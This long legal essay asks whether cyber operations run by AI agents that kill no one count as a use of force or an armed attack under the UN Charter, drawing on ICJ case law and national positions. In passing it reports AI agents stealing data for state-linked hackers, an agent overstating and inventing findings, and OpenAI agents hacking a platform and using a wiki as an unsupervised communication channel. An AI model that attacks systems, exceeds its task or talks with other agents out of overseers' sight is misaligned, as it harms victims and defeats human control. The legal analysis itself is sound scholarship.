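# Whether AI-driven attacks that kill no one fall below the threshold of armed attack

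## The two legal thresholds and the place of deaths in them

Under international law, a state may use force on its own authority only in self-defence against an armed attack. States wrote this rule into the United Nations Charter in 1945 with invading armies in mind. Since the late 1990s, lawyers have argued about how it applies to hostile operations against computer systems. The hardest cases are disabling operations, which stop systems or services from working without directly killing anyone.

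Suppose AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction, get into the network that clears a country's card payments and shut it down for four days. Shops turn customers away and employers miss a payday. Nobody dies, and engineers find no broken equipment. Intelligence officials are confident that a foreign government launched the agents. The cabinet asks its legal adviser whether it may respond with force, either by missile or by a cyber operation. The adviser must first decide whether the shutdown violated the ban on the use of force. If it did, the adviser must then decide whether it was grave enough to count as an armed attack, which would allow the country to use force in self-defence. Most states that have addressed the matter treat these as separate thresholds and set the second higher.

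### The Charter and how states read it

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to refrain from the "threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Article 51 makes an exception by preserving the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Collective self-defence, the basis of NATO's mutual defence clause, allows other states to help the victim. The Charter defines neither "force" nor "armed attack", and neither article mentions deaths.

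The same rules also exist as custom, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice had to apply custom in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, because an American reservation kept claims under the Charter outside the Court's jurisdiction. The Court found that both governments accepted Article 2(4) as a statement of customary law. It looked for wider agreement in states' attitudes to General Assembly resolutions, particularly the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations. The Court reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it appears to break it but defends its conduct by pleading an exception, so a customary rule does not require perfect compliance.

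Customary law depends partly on what states believe the law to be, so much of the present debate relies on official statements. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, point out that only states can make international law or interpret it with authority. Consensus among states can eventually produce an interpretation that binds everyone. Until then, each government has some latitude, provided that it interprets the text in good faith and in line with its purpose. A government's published account of how it thinks international law applies to cyber operations, known as a national position, is therefore evidence of the law as well as comment on it. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, count 36 states that had published one by the end of 2025; the African Union and the European Union have issued regional positions, but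 most governments still have none of their own.

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice advised that Articles 2(4) and 51 of the UN Charter cover any use of force, whatever the weapon. Schmitt and Pakkam report that no state denies that the ban on force applies to cyber operations. Cuba has resisted discussing self-defence in the cyber context, but UN expert groups that included every permanent member of the Security Council agreed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that the Charter governs cyber operations. The cabinet therefore cannot dismiss the payments case merely because it involved no conventional weapons.

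### What the Court decided in *Nicaragua*

The case arose from the American campaign against Nicaragua's government in the early 1980s. The United States laid mines in Nicaraguan waters, attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base, and armed and trained the *contras*, a rebel force. It pleaded collective self-defence, arguing that Nicaragua was supplying weapons to rebels in El Salvador and had carried out cross-border attacks on Honduras and Costa Rica. To judge that plea, the International Court of Justice had to explain what an armed attack is.

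Paragraph 191 of the judgment separates "the most grave forms of the use of force", which constitute armed attacks, from less grave forms. On this view, many uses of force are not armed attacks.

The Court set out the measure of gravity in paragraph 195, where it considered a state that sends armed bands over a border in place of its own troops. It held that such an operation is an armed attack if its "scale and effects" would have made it one, and not "a mere frontier incident", had regular forces carried it out. The phrase was thus first used to compare irregular troops with regular ones. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding restatement of the law on cyber operations (2013, second edition 2017), made it a general test for both thresholds. The Manual uses "scale" to mean how much happened and "effects" to mean what kind of harm followed. Many governments have since adopted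 the test.

The Court gave no criteria for applying it. Schmitt (2012) notes in *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law* that critics have roundly condemned the omission. Schmitt, general editor of the Tallinn Manual, thought it more useful to ask what kind of harm an operation caused than to rely on an undefined quantity.

In paragraph 228, which concerns the lower threshold, the Court found that arming and training the *contras* involved the threat or use of force against Nicaragua, although it had declined to treat the *contras*' own acts as acts of the United States. Merely giving them money was unlawful intervention but not a use of force. Under paragraph 195, however, supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, and this defeated the American self-defence plea over El Salvador. Some arms had crossed Nicaragua to the Salvadoran rebels between July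 1979 and early 1981. The Court held that this traffic would not amount to an armed attack even at its peak, and even if the Nicaraguan government had taken part in it.

The Tallinn Manual concludes from paragraph 228 of the Nicaragua judgment that a use of force need not itself injure anyone or damage anything. This gives limited support to the argument that a payments shutdown could be a use of force. Arming and training the contras counted as force because it supported fighting, and a shutdown of card payments may not support any.

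### The threshold gap and the American objection

Help of the kind the *contras* received falls into what lawyers call a gap, because it is an unlawful use of force but not an armed attack. On the prevailing view, a state targeted by an operation in this gap may not respond with force. It can respond with retorsion (unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats) or countermeasures (steps short of force that would otherwise be unlawful). It can also go to the Security Council, which can act with force against any threat to the peace.

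In that judgment, the International Court of Justice ruled that third states may not use force in response to conduct below the level of an armed attack, but it expressly left undecided how the direct victim may respond. Judge Bruno Simma argued in a later case that the victim of such lesser force could respond with forcible countermeasures. Schmitt notes that argument but sides with the opposite rule, that countermeasures must not involve force.

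Schmitt explains the gap between the two thresholds by the Charter's purpose. The Charter created a strong presumption against force and preferred collective action to unilateral action. But governments in 1945 feared being defenceless if the new Security Council failed to act, so they would not leave it entirely to the Council to deal with an attack by another state's armed forces. "Armed attack" referred to that danger. States were to take anything smaller to diplomacy or to the Council, so that a skirmish would not entitle either side to go to war.

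The United States does not accept that the gap exists. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, citing a 2012 speech by Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, says the right of self-defence potentially applies "against any illegal use of force". On this view, a use of deadly force does not have to meet any further threshold to be an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam quote the passage, which adds that any response must still be necessary and proportionate. Necessity rules out force where milder measures would be effective, and proportionality limits it to what the defence requires. A minor use of force would therefore permit only minor force in response, and might permit none.

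There is a practical case for having no gravity threshold. Such a threshold leaves the victim of real but limited force unable to respond lawfully with force, and an adversary who knows roughly where the threshold lies can stay below it. But without one, each government becomes the judge in its own case at a much lower level of violence, limited only by necessity and proportionality.

The American view has little support from other states as a statement of current law. Schmitt and Pakkam describe it as isolated, because no other state has publicly adopted it for cyber operations, and as an outlier, because many have sided with the Court. Switzerland, for example, holds that only the gravest violations of the ban on force are armed attacks, and the common position of the African Union's 55 members draws the same distinction. The number of states on each side matters legally because states'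 own views help form customary international law.

The American view, which leaves no gap between the two thresholds, would not by itself settle the payments case in the cabinet's favour. The shutdown would still have to be a use of force, and the United States gives death, injury and significant destruction as the likely marks of a cyber operation that qualifies. The disagreement would then be about whether lost services can amount to a use of force.

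### Deaths are neither necessary nor sufficient

The best-known example of a possible armed attack without a death comes from the Iran-Iraq War. On 14 April 1988 the American warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in international waters. The explosion damaged the ship and injured ten sailors, one seriously, but killed no one. Four days later American forces attacked two Iranian offshore oil complexes as part of a larger operation, Praying Mantis, which also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence, and Iran later sued the United States over the attacks on the oil complexes.

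In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) rejected the American claim of self-defence, but not because the crew of the mined warship had survived. The Court did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel could be enough to bring the right of self-defence into play (para. 72). A large part of the difficulty was proving that Iran had laid the mine. Investigators had found mines nearby with serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court considered this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since Iran and Iraq were both laying mines at the time. If an armed attack required a death, the Court could have dismissed the incident without examining serial numbers.

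Later in its reasoning, the Court did take the absence of deaths into account in deciding how much force the United States could use in return. In paragraph 77 it compared Praying Mantis with the event that had prompted it, the mining by an unidentified party of one warship, "severely damaged but not sunk, and without loss of life". It found the American response disproportionate but left open whether the mining could have justified any force.

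In paragraph 72, the Court only declined to rule out a possibility, so the paragraph supports only a limited conclusion. The incident also involved an explosive, a naval vessel and wounded sailors, none of which are present in the payments case.

The General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression offers a second line of argument. It lists acts including the blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces, and military occupation, however temporary, that results from an invasion or attack. Either can happen without bloodshed. A fleet may turn merchant ships away for a month without hurting anyone, and an outmatched government may order its soldiers not to resist. Blockade is probably the closest older parallel to a disabling operation, because the harm lies in halted trade and undelivered goods. The parallel is weakest on enforcement, because a blockade depends on warships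 that are ready to fire on anyone who tries to get through.

However, the list does not define armed attacks. The Assembly wrote the Definition to guide the Security Council in deciding whether an "act of aggression" has taken place, a finding that lets the Council use its powers under Article 39 of the Charter. Article 51 uses the term "armed attack" and gives the victim a right of self-defence. The Definition also provides that nothing in it enlarges or diminishes the Charter's rules on when force is lawful.

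Aggression and armed attack overlap to some extent. The French text of Article 51, which is as authentic as the English, uses *agression armée* for "armed attack". In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice also drew on the Definition of Aggression to explain what an armed attack is, but it used Article 3(g), on armed bands, which it accepted as customary law. The clause on blockade is good evidence that states have long ranked some coercion that kills no one among the most serious wrongs, but weaker evidence that such coercion permits the victim to use force.

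Fighting can also kill people without amounting to an armed attack. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award, Jus Ad Bellum* (2005) concerned the start of the war between the two countries. In the week from 6 May 1998, small patrols clashed near the town of Badme, along a remote and unmarked stretch of border. Eritrea alleged that Ethiopian militia had killed eight of its soldiers. On 12 May it sent at least two brigades, with tanks and artillery, to take Badme and other places, and it later argued that this was self-defence. The two governments disagreed sharply about where the first clashes happened and how many troops took part, but the Commission saw no need to settle the dispute. It held that localised encounters between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even when people are killed, and that Eritrea had therefore violated Article 2(4).

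The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's award formally binds only the two parties. Its reasoning on this point is very short, and the Commission did not explain how large a clash must be to count as an armed attack. Still, its conclusion is consistent with the *Nicaragua* judgment's category of a "frontier incident", and is hard to reconcile with any rule that a death is enough to make an incident an armed attack.

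In the payments case, the absence of deaths does not settle the adviser's answer, and the absence of damage to equipment is a greater obstacle to finding an armed attack. Schmitt argued in 2012 that the word "armed" refers to the kinds of harm that weapons cause, namely death or injury to people and damage to or destruction of objects. On his reading, tampering with data would not generally qualify unless it led to such harm. He presented this as the law then in force but considered it too narrow for societies that depend on computers, and he expected that states might come to include severe economic effects or serious disruption of public life. Several governments have since accepted that loss of function can amount to an armed attack if it is grave enough.

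### The other legal meaning of "attack"

News reports call almost any hostile intrusion a cyberattack, but "attack" has a narrower legal meaning in international humanitarian law, the rules on how the parties to a war must behave, whoever started it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. An operation that meets this definition must satisfy all the rules on targeting. The attacker has to aim at military objectives, refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and take precautions to reduce that harm. Military operations below the level of an attack face fewer limits. Whether a state may resort to force in the first place is a separate question, which depends on whether there has been an "armed attack".

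Lawyers in this second field are also divided over loss of function. Of the 24 states whose national positions mention the wartime notion of attack, Biggio and Kastelic classify six as restrictive because they look for physical harm. Another twelve take a wider view that can include disabling a system without damaging it, and six have left the matter open. Israel, one of the restrictive states, counts loss of function only when physical damage causes it or is expected to result from it, as when cutting power to a military airfield is likely to make an aircraft crash. The Tallinn drafters also disagreed, but most accepted that loss of function counts when restoring it requires replacing physical components. Law professor Rain Liivoja reports in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) that the question came up several times at that year's NATO-hosted conference on cyber conflict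 and remains unresolved.

A government can properly set different thresholds for an attack during a war and for an armed attack, so its position on one doesn't establish its position on the other. France holds that a wartime operation is an attack once the targeted system no longer provides its service, even if the interruption is temporary and reversible. It is more cautious about armed attacks. According to the French statement that Schmitt and Pakkam quote, a loss of function may well fall short of an armed attack, especially where the effects are "limited or reversible". Both positions make sense for a government that wants to contain violence, because a wide definition of attack in wartime brings hospitals and civilian power stations under the protection of the targeting rules, while a wide definition of armed attack in peacetime gives more states, on more occasions, a legal ground for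 using force.

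## Establishing what the AI did and which state answers for it

Before the adviser can apply either threshold to the payments shutdown, the government has to know what happened and whether a state is legally responsible for it. Investigators can often identify the machines an operation came from, and sometimes who was using them. Legal attribution is the further finding that the operation counts as a state's own act.

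Large systems also fail without any attacker, so a government cannot infer an attack from the scale of a disruption. In November 2026, outages blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries, grounded all air traffic in the United States and disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency. Some people suspected coordinated cyberterrorism, but according to *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), American officials blamed a rush to update software, because organisations were finding bugs with AI faster than their systems could absorb the fixes.

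### The documented AI-driven operations

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its model Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. People picked the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to intrusion, and decided what data to keep. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator needed two to ten minutes.

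The campaign stole information, and Anthropic describes no service that stopped working. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic could see only the use of its own model, but that gave it an unusually direct view of how people and software divided the work.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that nine federal, state and municipal agencies were targeted. The security firm Gambit recovered much of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine an intrusion at Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as the main technical executor and says OpenAI's GPT models analysed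 what it collected. Xcitium's *Claude AI and Critical Infrastructure* counts more than 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-driven commands across the wider campaign, or about five commands per prompt.

The attacker in Monterrey had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. After getting into the utility's office network in January 2026, the attacker told Claude to gather information about the network. Claude identified one server as a likely route to the systems that control water and drainage, classified it as a valuable target and tried to get in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. However, large amounts of government data and civilian records were stolen in the wider campaign.

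The next large case concerned Taiwan. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports the findings of Dream, an Israeli security firm that obtained about 1,400 of the attackers' files. Over roughly four days in early July 2026, up to eight AI agents at a time carried out 12 waves of activity. They mapped 21 connected government systems, took over more than 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then looked for weaknesses at a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

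Dream's account suggests that people steered the operation very little. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which confirmed the intrusion, described an attack from overseas that combined conventional hacking with AI agents. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, thought people had chosen the initial targets and objectives. The operation against Taiwan may therefore have resembled the 2025 espionage campaign more closely than the word "autonomous" suggests. On either account, the attackers stole data and left the services running.

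Reports from the second half of 2026 describe AI agents doing a growing share of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation linked to the Russian state that targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI-driven workflows ran much of the operation, from building tools to removing data, and the human operator intervened mainly to refine those workflows. The report also describes a criminal operation in which agents "performed nearly all of the work" of stealing access credentials from more than 40 corporate customers of one software provider in about 34 hours.

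In November Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. The attack targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google did not attribute it to a specific group or state.

Later that month Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. The agents broke into two of those operators without causing major disruption, and nobody has publicly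 identified who was behind the attacks.

### No confirmed shutdown of a physical service

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that an AI-driven operation has disabled a physical service such as power, water or transport. In May 2026, Dragos wrote that its investigations had not found adversaries using AI to disrupt infrastructure in this way. The closest later report comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to The Hacker News, some of these attacks caused downtime on internet-facing services. That is a loss of function, but a website outage is far less serious than a power grid failure.

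In October and November 2026, attackers changed the temperature of supermarket freezers in several European countries and spoiled the stock. They are not known to have used AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* that no government agency had identified them.

Some evidence suggests that AI-run operations are still rare. Wilson reports that researchers at Orange Cyberdefense, part of the French telecoms group, tracked 7,500 cyber extortion cases in the first nine months of 2026 and concluded that AI had run none of them. But extortion is only one kind of operation, and Orange's count ends at about the time the British agency saw the rise begin. The lack of a confirmed shutdown is also weak evidence about what agents will be able to do next. Sabin's October article, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water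 systems* (2026), describes research that found their ability in this area improving.

Suspected state groups have used AI agents to steal information, and agents have broken into infrastructure operators. But no government has publicly shown that another state used agents to stop a national service, as happens in the imagined payments shutdown.

### Evidence of who launched the agents

Anthropic found that an operation's sophistication is no longer a sign that a state was behind it, as investigators used to assume. A lone political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns against multiple victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. They can all use similar software, some of it free to download.

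Other clues are weak. Google's conclusion that the operators spoke Russian is based on comments in the code. Dream noticed that the Taiwan files switched between Simplified and Traditional Chinese, which pointed to a Chinese-speaking operator. Language may indicate who wrote a file, but not whose orders the writer was following, and a careful attacker can plant text in another language.

However, agents leave more written evidence than human hackers usually do. Dragos examined over 350 files from the Mexican intrusion, most of them scripts written by AI, and Dream had the attackers' own status reports. Anthropic had records of how the operators used its model. Such evidence can show what a person told an agent to do and when that person intervened, but it rarely shows who employed them. An attacker who runs a model on private machines also leaves no record with an AI company, and the system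 Google described used both locally hosted and commercial models.

International law does not fix how much proof a government needs before it acts in self-defence. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice placed the burden of proof on the state that claimed self-defence, and was not persuaded by the serial numbers on the mines. France and the United Kingdom hold that a state has no legal duty to publish its evidence when it accuses another. A government can therefore decide on the basis of secret intelligence, but it may later have to prove the facts in court. Doubt about whether the evidence is sufficient also weakens deterrence, since an attacker may expect the victim to hesitate.

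### When an operation counts as a state's own act

The rules on attribution are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of these rules as customary law. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state, whether the organ is an army, an intelligence service or a ministry. Under Article 8, the conduct of private people is the state's if they were in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carried it out.

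The International Court of Justice reads "control" narrowly. In *Nicaragua* it held that the *contras*' violations would be American acts only if the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which they occurred. Financing, training and equipping the rebels, choosing their targets and planning their operations as a whole were not enough. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test in *Tadić*. A state needed only overall control of an organised armed group, meaning that it helped to coordinate or plan the group's general military activity as well as supporting it. The International Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

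*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomy does not change how Article 4 or Article 8 applies, because neither depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. This is clearly right for Article 4. Article 8 needs slightly more care because it refers to "a person or group of persons", and an AI agent is legally neither. The simplest solution is to treat the agent as equipment and ask who launched and directed it.

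If a foreign army's cyber command ran the agents that shut down the payments network, the operation is legally the foreign state's act, because the command is an organ of that state. This is true even though software did nine-tenths of the work. The victim state does not have to show that an officer approved each step or that the foreign state's leaders knew, but it still has to prove that the command ran the agents.

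Attribution is much harder if a criminal group ran the agents from a country whose police leave it alone as long as its victims are foreign, because tolerating a group does not amount to instructing or controlling it. Even a state that had supplied money, computers and the agents could argue, from *Nicaragua*, that it had only equipped the group. An official's order to shut down the payments network would change the result, because instructions are enough under Article 8. A continuing official role in the operation might also change it. In the campaign Anthropic uncovered in 2025, people had to authorise each escalation. If a state's officer held that power over a criminal group's agents, the victim would have a strong argument that the state had effective control of the operation.

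Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it as its own. The International Court applied the same idea in 1980 to Iran, whose government had endorsed the militants' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. A government that merely praised the shutdown would probably not meet this standard.

A state that tolerates a criminal group on its territory may still have broken the law in another way. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about how far this duty extends to cyber operations. Even where it applies, a host state that breaches it is responsible for failing to act, which does not make the criminals' operation an attack by that state.

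A strict control test helps keep states from being blamed, and possibly attacked, for operations they did not order. But it also gives governments a reason to work through proxies, and AI agents probably make this problem worse. The *contras* depended heavily on outside money, weapons and training, and this support left evidence of American involvement. A small criminal group with capable agents needs less help, so a state's part in its work may leave fewer traces.

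### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that AI agents can cause trouble without being told to. In one, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Otto notes that the agent did not appear to be aiming at specific targets. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) describes the other, in which thousands of agents turned an obscure German wiki into an improvised communications channel. Researchers found 18,000 posts there from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI is a private company, so the agents' actions were not acts of the United States unless American officials had instructed or controlled them.

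The analysis would be different if an army's agent behaved this way. Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ acting in its official capacity counts as the state's own, even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, uses this rule to argue that states remain responsible for what their AI systems do.

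Article 7 does not fit perfectly, because states were thinking of disobedient soldiers and officials, and an agent holds no office. But treating the agent as equipment gives much the same result. The unit's decision to launch it was an act of the state, though the harm must still have followed closely enough from that decision. Marques would judge this by foreseeability, so that a state that deploys an AI system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision should answer for harm caused by the system's predictable behaviour. He points to Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and then spread beyond its intended target. In his view, only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation of the system by someone else might break the chain of causation.

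Foreseeability is a flexible standard, and a state could claim that a particular failure was unlike anything it had seen in testing. That claim is weaker after the incidents of 2026, because a government can now hardly call it unforeseeable that an agent with broad access might act outside its task. Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause that, unlike Article 7, would excuse a state if its system had met a set standard of human control when deployed and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

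Whether a state is responsible for a private contractor's agent depends on what the state asked for and how much control it had. Under the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even if the contractor ignored a particular instruction. A ministry that hired a firm to study foreign payment systems from public sources would have a reasonable defence if the firm's agent shut down one of those systems. The defence would be much weaker if ministry officials had been supervising the agent day to day.

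### Whether anyone has to intend the harm

Suppose a military unit had launched the agent in Monterrey with the same instruction to gather information, and the agent had reached the control systems and stopped the pumps. The act would be attributable to the state, but no human would have decided to cut off a city's water, and the state would surely say it was only engaged in espionage.

The Articles on State Responsibility do not make intent a general condition of responsibility. Whether intent is required depends on the rule the state is accused of breaking. Marques argues that the test under the law on force is effects and foreseeability, and he reads paragraph 195 of *Nicaragua* as setting intentions aside. That reading goes too far, because the paragraph does not discuss intention.

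The Tallinn Manual gives his position better support. Its experts considered a case in which one state spies on another and unexpectedly does significant damage to its critical infrastructure. The majority thought intention was irrelevant and looked only at scale and effects, though some experts were unwilling to call the operation an armed attack. The Manual counts all reasonably foreseeable effects, such as illness after an operation against a water purification plant.

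In two judgments, however, the International Court did consider what the attacker had meant to do. In paragraph 231 of *Nicaragua*, it said it could not easily classify certain incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica because it knew so little about their circumstances or possible motivations. Paragraph 64 of *Oil Platforms* concerns a missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometres away, that hit an American-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters. The Court reasoned that the missile could not have been aimed at that ship and was "simply programmed to hit some target" in the area. It also found no proof that Iran had laid a mine with the specific intention of harming the tanker *Bridgeton* or other American vessels.

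A state whose agent had chosen its own target would be likely to cite that passage. How much the passage helps depends on what the operator left the agent to decide. If a unit told its agents to find and disable the weakest part of a named country's financial system, the attack would still be directed at that country even though the agents chose the payments network. If the agents strayed into a third country's bank, that country would find it harder to show that anyone had attacked it, though under the Tallinn majority's view it could still rely on the effects.

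Intent also matters when the victim decides how to respond, because force in self-defence has to be necessary. A state that promptly admits the mistake, stops its agent and helps to restore the service gives its victim little reason to use force. The Tallinn experts who thought intention irrelevant to classifying an operation as an armed attack accepted that the necessity requirement would be a significant obstacle to using force in such a case. The payments shutdown is harder to excuse as an accident, since a government that wanted to stop its agents had four days to do so.

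### Self-defence against a group that no state controls

If the government cannot attribute the shutdown to a state, it may ask whether it could use force against the criminal group itself. The group is on another state's territory, so striking it would also infringe that state's rights.

Article 51 does not say who must carry out an armed attack. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council passed two resolutions that recognised the right of self-defence without naming a state as the attacker. The International Court of Justice has been more cautious. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, it described Article 51 as concerning an armed attack by one state against another. In its 2005 judgment in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it declined to decide whether the right extends to large-scale attacks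 by irregular forces.

States remain divided over whether self-defence is allowed against an armed attack by a non-state group. Brazil's national position allows it only against an armed attack carried out by a state or attributable to one. France takes the same general view but acknowledges that it made an exception in Syria, where it invoked self-defence against Islamic State, which it regarded as having the characteristics of a "quasi-state". It also accepts that general practice may shift towards a wider right. Most of the Tallinn experts thought state practice had already established a right of self-defence against non-state groups, including in response to cyber operations grave enough to be armed attacks. They would let the victim state act on the host state's territory without its consent if the host was unable or unwilling to stop the group.

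Those who favour the wider right argue that the victim of a grave attack should be able to defend itself even if its attacker is not a government. Opponents reply that the host state would suffer force on its territory even though it neither ordered nor controlled the attack. Cyber operations make this objection more pressing, because a group can run its agents on rented or hijacked machines in several countries that may have no other connection with it.

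Brazil's position therefore rules out force against a group that a state merely tolerates, however serious the shutdown. Under the Tallinn majority's view, an adviser could still consider whether the shutdown was grave enough to be an armed attack. Neither view allows the AI agents themselves to be treated as the non-state attacker, since software has no legal standing of its own and some person or organisation launched it.

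### Whether the use of AI changes the classification

Legal scholars, some with technical or operational experience, discussed AI in cyber operations at an online workshop that the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy organised on 12 and 13 November 2025. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) records that participants expected AI to make operations larger, more successful, harder to detect and easier for states and private groups to mount. They disagreed on whether this posed a new problem for the law.

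Some workshop participants argued that AI changes cyber operations in degree, not in kind, because the range of possible effects stays the same. They concluded that the existing rules were generally sufficient. Others warned that, given how fast the technology was developing, the scale and frequency of operations might soon exceed states' capacity to fix weaknesses and protect their systems. They wanted lawyers to keep their conclusions open to revision. The workshop dealt mainly with the law of armed conflict, but the same disagreement arises over the use of force in peacetime.

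The operations confirmed since then give each group some support. They have mainly stolen data, as human hackers had done for decades, but they move faster. Italy's national response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours, according to The Hacker News, and the British agency says the attacks have changed in their speed, persistence and low cost. This is good evidence that defenders may be overwhelmed, but it does not by itself show that "armed attack" needs a new meaning, since a clear rule can still be broken too often to enforce.

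A test based on effects gives AI no special legal status. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) reports an expert panel's reasoning from September 2025 that if consequences determine whether a wartime operation is an attack, it may be irrelevant that AI helped to carry it out. The same holds for the UN Charter's rules on force, which apply regardless of the weapon used, according to paragraph 39 of the International Court of Justice's nuclear weapons opinion. If forty specialists shut down a payments network for four days, and AI agents shut down another for just as long with the same results, the two operations belong in the same legal category.

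Under paragraph 39, a state cannot escape the rules by choosing a new weapon. But the paragraph does not make every harmful tool a weapon, so using AI cannot turn an operation into a use of force if its effects would not otherwise qualify. In paragraph 36, the Court said it had to take account of the unique characteristics of nuclear weapons, especially their destructive capacity. The features of AI agents can likewise matter indirectly, through their effects. If their speed let them disable fifty banks before anyone could respond, where a human team might have managed three, a lawyer would have to assess the effects of disabling all fifty.

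## Deciding whether the harm amounts to a use of force

Once the adviser is satisfied that a foreign state shut down the payments network, the adviser must decide whether the shutdown was a use of force, the lower of the two thresholds. Schmitt and Pakkam found that every government that has addressed the question looks at consequences, so the adviser needs a sound account of the harm before applying any legal test.

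### Measuring the harm

Physical damage is the simplest harm to establish, because engineers can inspect the equipment and price the repairs. For loss of function, the adviser has to record how long the service was down, how many people relied on it, and what it took to restore it. Combining these into one number can mislead. A four-hour power cut to a million homes and a 400-hour cut to 10,000 homes both come to four million household-hours, but most families can manage four hours without power, while few can live normally without it for nearly 17 days.

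Whether the harm can be reversed may also matter, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not specify whether the effects of force have to last. A bank's loss of records is temporary if it can restore them from a backup, but permanent if it has lost the only copy, even if its computers are running again the next morning. Pobjie (2024) concludes in *Elements of ‘Use of Force’* that Article 2(4) leaves room for temporary effects, but that states have not yet shown whether they agree. When North Korea disrupted GPS signals in 2016, South Korea complained to the Security Council of a provocation that threatened its security, but it invoked neither Article 2(4) nor self-defence.

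Economic loss is easy to exaggerate. Suppose card payments in the country total $2 billion a day. A four-day shutdown blocks $8 billion of payments, but if customers still make three-quarters of those purchases by value, either in cash or a week later, shops lose $2 billion in sales. Other costs, such as bankruptcies, appear later and usually have several causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) lists the difficulty of quantifying damage, economic or otherwise, as a particular problem with cyber incidents.

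### Deaths that appear later

An outage that kills nobody on the first day may still raise the death rate. Researchers usually check for this by estimating excess mortality, the number of deaths above the number expected for that place and time of year.

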